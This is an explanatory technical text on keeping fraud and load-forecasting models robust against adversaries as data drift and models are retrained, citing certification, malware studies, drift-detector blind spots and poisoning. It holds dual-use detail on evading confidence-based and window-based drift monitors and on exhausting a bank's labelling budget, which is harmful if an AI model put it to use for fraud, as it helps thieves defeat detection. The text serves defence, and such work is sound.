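Smoothing can come with a certificate, a mathematical guarantee about every change up to a certain size, including changes that no tester has tried. For a classifier, the smoothed model gives the answer that most noisy copies of the input receive. *Quadratic Advantage with Quantum Randomized Smoothing Applied to Time-Series Analysis* (2024) gives the standard formula for the size of change covered:

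radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is a cautious estimate of the share of copies that receive the winning answer, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.32, so no change with an L2 norm below 0.32 can alter the answer. If the bank estimates p from 1,000 noisy copies, it must run the model 1,000 times for each payment.

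This covers very little of what a thief can do. If one unit stands for 50 euros, as in the PGD example, the radius protects against lowering the amount by up to 16 euros. Switching to another type of device moves the record by 1.41, far outside the radius. Covering that switch with p = 0.9 would require noise with a standard deviation of 1.1, which would hide which device the customer used. Adding a payment to the card's history may also change several features at once, which all count towards the distance.

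For a forecaster, the certificate limits how far the forecast can move. If the smoothed forecast for one hour is normally distributed with standard deviation s, the bound of Yoon and colleagues becomes, for very small changes δ,

shift in the forecast ≤ (s / σ) · L2 norm of δ

The shift is the average difference between matching quantiles of the forecasts with and without the change. With s = 20 megawatts and σ = 10, changing one reading by 1 megawatt moves the forecast by at most 2 megawatts. A change of 1 megawatt in all 96 readings has an L2 norm of 9.8 and can move the forecast by almost 20 megawatts. Even if the bound held for changes of 50 megawatts per reading, it would allow a shift of 980 megawatts, which is too large to be useful for a load of 500 megawatts.

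Neither certificate guarantees that the original output was right. If the model misses a fraud, the certificate guarantees that the model will also miss slightly altered versions of that fraud. If fraud has drifted, a bank can still compute a valid certificate for each new payment, but more of the certified answers may be wrong. The bank therefore has to use recent data to remeasure the share of payments that are both certified and correctly classified.

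Some recent papers use "certified" differently. The guarantee in *GeoCert* (2026) concerns how far forecasts can violate set constraints. *GeoCert* reports a mean squared error of 0.168 for its certified forecaster under 20% random noise, compared with 0.189 and 0.196 for two standard models, but the test involved no attacker. *Fortifying Time Series* (2026) certifies anomaly detectors using dynamic time warping, a distance that allows one series to stretch in time to match another. A daily peak that comes an hour late can then count as a small change, although the L2 norm of that change may be large.

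The exact solver described earlier can include feature rules and costs, so for tree ensembles its proofs can match a thief's real options more closely than proofs based on random noise.

### Measures outside training

The simplest defence is to rely less on features that an attacker can change. A bank can train one model on all its features and another only on those outside the attacker's control, then compare them on recent data. If the second model is nearly as good, the bank can use it alone. If it is much worse, the bank can use the first model and send a payment to review when the second gives it a much higher fraud score.

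A feature is safe only if the attacker can neither change it nor choose among records with different values. A thief can't edit a card's history, for example, but can switch to a card with a better history. In the Feedzai tests, switching or resetting the card was among the most effective attacks.

A bank may also be able to keep a changeable feature but restrict how the model uses it. The cost-aware tree paper cites malware detectors whose scores can never fall when certain features increase, so adding harmless code to a program can't make it look safer through those features. A fraud model could treat the number of recent payments the same way, so that extra purchases never lower the score through the count, though they could still lower it through the average amount.

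A bank can slow an attacker's search by hiding the fraud score and the reason for a refusal, and by limiting repeated attempts from one device. Hiding the reason also makes it harder for honest customers to find out why a payment failed. The bank can't hide whether a payment went through, and Chen and colleagues point out that some attacks need only a model's decisions. The FRAUD-RLA attack learned only from whether payments were accepted or declined.

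Human review can catch frauds that a model is unsure about, but only if investigators have few enough alarms to check. Feedzai's ordinary model caught 58% of frauds at a false-alarm rate of 1%, on online payments of which 1.2% were fraudulent. Among 100,000 such payments, investigators would see about 696 frauds and 988 false alarms. But the dataset included every card with a fraud and only 5% of the others. Real traffic could have up to 20 times as many genuine payments for each fraud, and at that ratio only about 3% of alarms would be real frauds. Banks should therefore count the extra alarms when evaluating any defence that raises the false-alarm rate.

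## Keeping a model robust as data drift and it is retrained

A robustness result applies to one version of a model, tested on data from one period against one set of attacks. The model, the data and the attacks all change while the model is in use, and robustness can fall even if standard performance metrics stay the same.

### How a result expires

The small fraud model from the PGD example computes z = 2x₁ − x₂ − 1 from the amount and the waiting time, and blocks a payment if z is above 0. With an L-infinity budget of 0.3, an attacker can lower z by at most 0.3 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.9. Suppose thieves move to cheaper goods, so that this year's frauds have lower z than last year's.

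| | z of five frauds | Caught without an attack | Caught under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 0.5, 1.2, 1.6, 2.0, 2.4 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| This year | 0.2, 0.6, 0.8, 1.1, 1.5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The bank still catches every unaltered fraud, so its monthly report shows no problem. But three of the five frauds are now close enough to the threshold for the same attack to get them through.

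Retraining can have the same effect. Suppose an update changes the formula to z = 3x₁ − x₂ − 2.2. For a fraud at (1.3, 0.6), z rises from 1.0 to 1.1, so the model is slightly more confident that it is fraud. But the larger weight on the amount lets the attacker lower z by 1.2 instead of 0.9, so the fraud now passes.

Attackers also learn new methods. If thieves find a way to make their device look like the cardholder's, the set S of possible changes grows, and a test that treated the device as immutable no longer covers what they can do.

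### Why the best dated evidence comes from malware

To measure how robustness changes over the years, researchers need dated examples that they can still alter and resubmit. Malware works for this because many detectors read only the app's file. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) collected more than a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025. A detector trained on apps from 2013 and 2014 missed 1.7% of the malware from those years, 51% of the malware from 2016 and 2017, and 64% of the malware from 2018 to 2025. Over the same periods, its F1 score fell from 97 to 59 and then 47 out of 100.

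A payment is harder to replay, because its features depend on the card's history and on the bank's code at the time. Banks also rarely publish their data. In both problems, though, attackers adapt to the detector and labels are expensive.

The percentages from malware studies are unlikely to carry over to payment fraud. A malware author can easily test many versions of one file, while a thief can lose a card with each declined payment. Malicious apps make up about 10% of the data in the main study below, far more than the usual share of payments that are fraudulent. Payment data also has patterns that repeat every year. The malware results are therefore better evidence about which update policies fail than about how often a thief would succeed.

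### Older detectors are easier to attack

*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacker by reinforcement learning, as FRAUD-RLA does for payments. The attacker learns which changes to make to a malicious app, without affecting what the app does, and when to submit the modified app. It trains on a surrogate detector, then gets 20 attempts per app against the target detector, where it sees only whether the app is classified as malicious. The tests covered seven types of detector, trained on apps from 2021 or 2022.

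| Date of the malware | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Same year as the detector's training data | 70.0% |
| One year later | 78.7% |
| Two years later | 89.4% |
| Three years later | 95.4% |

The tests used only malware that all seven types of detector caught before the attack, so the increase doesn't come from apps they would have missed without it. As in the example above, a detector can still catch newer malware but with less room for error. The three-year figure is the least certain because the data end in 2024, so only detectors trained on 2021 apps could be tested three years later.

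The attacker's skills lost much less of their effectiveness over time than the detectors did. When the surrogate and target had the same design, 96.6% of attacks succeeded, whether or not the two models were trained in the same year. Altered apps that had fooled the surrogate fooled the target only 59.4% of the time when the attacker submitted them without further changes. A tester who saves old adversarial records and replays them after each update will therefore underestimate an attacker who can adjust. Saving the attack program and rerunning it against each updated model is a better test.

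### Five update policies

McFadden and colleagues then compared five ways of maintaining a detector over up to three years. In active learning, the defender labelled the 400 apps the detector was least certain about each month and retrained it with them. In robust active learning, the defender also ran a new attack on that month's malware and added the altered apps to the training data.

| Update policy | Average F1 without an attack | White-box success | Black-box success |
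|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 26.7 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Active learning | 49.8 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Adversarial training once, no updates | 29.5 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial training once, then active learning | 47.9 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Adversarial training once, then robust active learning | 49.0 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Active learning almost doubled the average F1 score but did little against the attacks, so retraining every month on the latest payments may not make a bank's model harder to evade. The fourth row matters most for a bank that has already hardened its model. Ordinary updates gradually undid the hardening, and the success rate of white-box attacks rose from 0.1% to 19.4%. Including attacked samples in each update prevented nearly all of this loss of robustness, and F1 was less than one point below that of ordinary active learning.

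These attackers learned their methods at the start and never changed them, while the defender updated every month. In a separate test, attackers who could train against the hardened detectors succeeded on 9.9% of malware, roughly a hundred times the rate in the table. The 0.6% is therefore evidence that robust updates protect against an old attack, but not that they would stop an attacker who also learns each month.

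In another experiment, the defender hardened the detectors using only half of the available changes to an app. Against the same detectors and test apps, an attacker limited to that half succeeded 8.7% of the time, while one who could use all the changes succeeded 91.3% of the time. Doubling the attacker's options at once is an extreme test, but it shows that adversarial training protected mainly against the changes it had included. A bank therefore needs to update its list of mutable features as regularly as its model.

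### A detector designed for drift

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) tested AdvDA, a Windows malware detector designed to adapt to drift. AdvDA trains on many older labelled files and a few new ones. One part of the network is trained to tell old files from new ones, while another is trained to describe the files so that the first part can't tell them apart. The classifier then relies on patterns that the two periods share. The study updated AdvDA each month with 500 newly labelled files and tested it on the next month's malware, for five months in 2024.

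The researchers tested the detector against two attacks. PGD, with full access to the model, altered the numbers that the detector reads. MalGuise, a black-box attack with access to the detector's scores, altered the program itself without changing what it does. Without a defence, PGD succeeded every time and MalGuise 13% of the time. To defend the detector, they replaced some or all of the training files with attacked versions at each update.

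| Training data | PGD success, small budget | MalGuise success | Malware caught without an attack | Hours per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered files | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| PGD on old and new files | 3.2% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 |
| MalGuise on new files only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| MalGuise on old and new files | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

Neither defence helped against the other attack. PGD makes small changes throughout the input, while MalGuise makes large changes in a few places. The defence against PGD also weakened when the attacker could make changes four times as large, with the attack's success rate rising from 3.2% to 75.9%. Training against these larger changes reduced the rate to 12.1%, but the detector then caught only 57.5% of unaltered malware.

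The results also depended on which files the defender attacked. When the defender used PGD on only the new files, attacks still succeeded 28.6% of the time, so the old files had to be included. For MalGuise, adding the old files improved robustness by less than two percentage points and made the detector miss more than two thirds of unaltered malware. A bank has to test whether to attack its whole payment archive or just the latest months.

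PGD's 100% success rate is weak evidence about real attacks, because the altered input numbers may not correspond to a working program. MalGuise is more realistic, but its 13% success rate seems to depend on the detector's design, since it fooled a different detector more than 90% of the time. The tests used only malware that all nine versions of the detector caught, sometimes as few as 54 files, and the difference between 5.1% and 3.2% is small compared with the variation between months.

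### How hostile change avoids detection

A bank also needs to notice when something changes between updates. It usually can't wait for labels, so many monitors track the inputs or the model's confidence. Sethi and Kantardzic show how an attacker can evade a monitor that tracks confidence. Their simulated attacker first sends test inputs, which make up 5% of the malicious traffic, too few to noticeably reduce accuracy. It then trains its own models on the responses, discards any input on which those models disagree, and bases the main attack on the rest.

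The attack therefore produces records that the defender's model classifies confidently. Natural drift often makes a model unsure about some records, so counting uncertain predictions can reveal it, but this attack avoids creating such uncertainty. Active learning that selects only uncertain records for labelling may also miss the attack, since it would never select a fraud that the model confidently accepts.

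In the worst case, the attacker learns to imitate genuine payments so well that no model can tell the fraudulent ones apart using the existing features. Retraining then doesn't help, and the bank has to collect new information about each payment.

### Drift that a time-window comparison misses

Monitors of the inputs usually compare two time windows. A reference window shows what was normal, a current window holds recent data, and a statistical test raises an alarm if they differ too much. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, worked out which changes such a detector can't see. They mix two kinds of data, P and Q, in proportions that vary over time:

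data at time t = f(t) · P + (1 − f(t)) · Q

The detector misses the drift if the average of f is the same in both windows of every pair it compares. Better statistics don't help, because the two windows contain the same mixture.

Suppose a bank checks for drift by comparing the average in each seven-day window with that of the seven days before it. Small fuel payments, which thieves use to test stolen cards, make up 3% of payments every day. The thieves then concentrate on Saturdays, so the share becomes 9% on Saturdays and 2% on other days. Every full week still averages (9 + 6 × 2) / 7 = 3%, so the comparison shows no difference. The average changes only in windows that span the switch. A window with four old days at 3% and three new ones at 2% averages 2.6%, which may be too small a dip to cause an alarm.

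| Reference window | Changes the detector can't see |
|---|---|
| The period just before the current window, of the same length | Any pattern that repeats once per window length |
| A fixed period at the start | The same, if the average also matches the starting period |
| All data so far | Changes within the starting period, if the data then stay constant at its average |

Hinder and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data. When a pattern repeated every 100 records, a detector with two sliding windows of 100 records found no significant difference between them, but one whose reference window kept growing detected the drift. A detector that moves forward in whole blocks also misses any change that happens within a block. One that tests each feature separately can miss a change in how features relate, for example if high amounts move from daytime to night but the overall distributions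 of amounts and hours stay the same.

Combining detectors solves this, because a change then has to be invisible to all of them. If the bank compares ten-day windows as well as seven-day ones, a pattern stays hidden only if it repeats both every seven days and every ten days. For daily figures, that means every day must be the same. Adding 14-day windows instead would not help, because a weekly pattern also repeats every 14 days.

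These blind spots can be useful. In a water network, a detector with one-day windows reacted to weekends, while one with one-week windows ignored them and mainly found a leak. A grid operator might choose one-week windows for the same reason, but would then miss false readings that follow a weekly pattern. The weakness is mathematical, and no one has yet recorded a crime that exploits it. An attacker would have to control enough of the data to shape the average, and know or guess the window length.

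Detectors can also miss ordinary drift if it is small. In a simulation in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026), the most sensitive of three alarm settings caught a weak, sudden change 67% of the time with the shortest window and 93% with the longest. With the least sensitive setting, the rates were 7% and 33%. Longer windows also caused more false alarms. The simulation did not include gradual changes, which a patient attacker might prefer.

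### A second model that attackers can't probe

Sethi and Kantardzic propose a system, Predict-Detect, that hides some information from attackers. It ranks the features by importance and assigns them alternately to two models. The first model makes all the decisions. The second model's predictions are kept inside the bank and can't be inferred from those decisions. An attacker can learn to fool the first model, but querying the system doesn't reveal which values would fool the second. If the two models start to disagree more often than usual, someone may be attacking.

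The system updates the disagreement rate after every record:

new rate = λ · old rate + (1 − λ) · d

Here d is 1 if the models disagree and 0 if they agree. With λ = 0.998, the rate reflects roughly the last 500 records. An alarm goes off when the rate moves more than three standard deviations from normal. If the normal rate is 4% and the standard deviation is 0.5 points, the upper limit is 5.5%. An attack that makes the models disagree on 10% of records would push the rate to that limit after about 144 records on average. After an alarm, the system requests labels and retrains only if they confirm that accuracy has fallen.

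The next table shows average accuracy on two datasets over five successive attacks, with retraining after each confirmed drift.

| Method | Records labelled | Phishing pages | Bots, from mouse movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | None | 50.7% | 54.8% |
| Monitor of uncertain predictions | 0 to 2% | 62.4% | 54.9% |
| Predict-Detect, same split of features throughout | 6% | 93.1% | 96.5% |
| Predict-Detect, new split after each attack | 5% | 94.7% | 96.8% |
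| Monitor of accuracy, with immediate labels | 100% | 95.7% | 97.6% |

Predict-Detect performed nearly as well as a monitor that receives every label immediately. Splitting the features again after each attack was slightly more accurate, but it moves hidden features into the exposed model, where an attacker could learn them over time.

The test was much easier than detecting card fraud, because half of all records were malicious. If frauds are 0.2% of payments, disagreement on every fraud adds at most 0.2 points to the rate, too little to reach the 5.5% limit. A bank would have to track disagreement within small groups, such as new cards at one type of merchant. The design also needs two sets of features that each predict fraud well. The attackers in the test never tried to fool the hidden model, but a thief who imitates the cardholder in every respect might fool it by accident.

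Disagreement between models is also useful for deciding which records to label. In a test on artificial data with 5% malicious records, 5% of the records collected after an alarm could be labeled. Choosing these at random produced a training set that was 4% malicious and an F1 score of 0.66. Choosing up to half of them from records on which the models disagreed raised the malicious share to 48% and the F1 score to 0.84.

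### What label and deployment delays cost

An alarm does not fix the model. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) defines the data available for retraining at time t as

S(t) = all pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) with i ≤ t and oᵢ ≤ t

where oᵢ is the time when the label of record i arrives. For a payment that the bank blocked and never investigated, oᵢ is infinite. A new model must then go through checks before the bank can use it.

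Simonetto, Cordy and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts*, measured the effect of delays at BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg. Labels there typically take 10 days to arrive, and deployment takes another 28. If thieves find a new method on 1 March, the first model trained on examples of it can go live on 8 April at the earliest. If the labels came from chargebacks that take 120 days, the wait would be almost five months.

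The researchers replayed 1.1 million transactions from 5.6 years and compared fixed retraining schedules with drift detectors. The best Matthews correlation coefficient was 0.5909 without delays and 0.5871 with them. At this bank, a difference of 0.01 corresponds to about 3,000 transactions, so this gap corresponds to roughly 1,100. The researchers also report that ignoring delays overstates the benefit of drift detectors by up to 39.86%. They seem to measure that benefit as the improvement over never retraining, since the scores themselves differ by less than 1%.

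Delays also changed which strategy was best. Without them, a detector that watches for a lasting rise in errors did best. A different error-based detector did best with delays, beating the best fixed schedule with 32 retrainings instead of 136. Many settings that were among the best for a 28-day deployment delay lost that position when the delay was halved or doubled, so a bank that speeds up its approval process should retune its detectors.

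On a third dataset, in which the model predicts whether electricity prices will rise or fall, no retraining schedule beat the original model when the total delay was 38 days. The market had changed by the time a new model went live. Frequent retraining did help when the total delay was 10 days. An operator whose load data arrive within hours can still lose this benefit if approval is slow.

More data did not always help either. The bank's model did best when trained on the latest 400,000 transactions rather than on all of them. But a short training window can leave out old types of fraud, and thieves may return to a method once the model no longer detects it. Keeping a sample of old frauds in every training set would reduce this risk.

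None of these tests included an attacker. Waiting could do more harm if there is one, because thieves can use a successful method more often while it still works. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) recommends keeping spare human review capacity for this period.

### When live inputs become training data

Every update also gives attackers a chance to influence the next model. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, distinguish attackers who insert single false records from those who insert a whole consistent pattern. Single records can look like noise, and a filter may remove them. A consistent pattern looks like real drift, so it can cause three kinds of damage:

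- The model adapts to a change that isn't real and becomes less accurate.
- False records contradict a real change that is happening at the same time, and the model adapts to it slowly or not at all.
- Experts spend their time labelling the false records.

The last of these can work even if every label is correct. Suppose a bank labels the 400 payments each month that its model is least certain about. Someone could use up most of a month's labels by making 300 strange but genuine two-euro payments with their own cards, at a cost of 600 euros. The model would also learn that such payments are genuine, which might help the same person commit fraud later.

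Korycki and Krawczyk's detector is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct recent records. If its reconstruction errors keep rising from batch to batch, the data have probably changed. To distinguish real drift from attacks, they assume that real drift becomes more common over time, while attacks are intermittent and make up a small share of the data. An attacker could break this assumption by slowly increasing the number of false records.

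BGL BNP Paribas doesn't allow models to learn from live data without manual checks. This slows updates but gives staff a chance to find false records. The load forecaster needs similar checks, because a falsified meter reading stays in the history and is later used as the "true" load in training. Comparing meter readings with independent measurements, such as the output of power stations, can reveal false readings before the next update.

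### An update routine

The following routine is for the fraud model. It also works for the load forecaster, with forecast errors in place of missed frauds.

1. **Set an expiry date.** Record which model version, data period, rules and attacks each robustness result covers. Repeat the test after every update and at least every few months, even if nothing seems to have changed.
2. **Monitor in several ways.** Compare windows of different lengths that share no common factor, such as seven and ten days. Track disagreement with a hidden model in small groups of payments. Use the control group of approved payments to measure recall once its labels arrive.
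3. **Spread the labels.** Divide them between payments the model is unsure about, payments on which the two models disagree, and a random sample. Limit how many can come from one card, customer or merchant.
4. **Find out what changed before acting.** *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) considers four responses to drift in credit data: do nothing, recalibrate the scores, retrain, or both. Recalibration suits a change in the share of fraud. It usually leaves the ranking of payments as it was, so it won't expose a fraud that has learned to look genuine.
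5. **Cover the waiting time.** If the cause is a new type of attack, send matching payments to human review or add a temporary rule until the new model is ready.
6. **Screen the new training data.** Leave out payments whose labels could still change. Train one model with the newest data and one without, and have an investigator look at the payments on which they differ most.
7. **Update the attacker as well.** Ask investigators which new methods they have seen, and revise the mutable features, costs and feasibility rules. Run new attacks on recent frauds and include the altered frauds, with their correct labels, in the training data.
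8. **Test the new model against the old one.** Use the latest labelled payments, which neither model has trained on, and set both models to the same false-alarm rate. Attack each model afresh, including with a method that played no part in training. Release the new model only if it is acceptable both with and without an attack.
9. **Keep the old model ready.** Introduce the new one on a small share of payments first, and switch back if losses rise. Before switching back, check that the old model still resists the current attacks, since its own test result may have expired.
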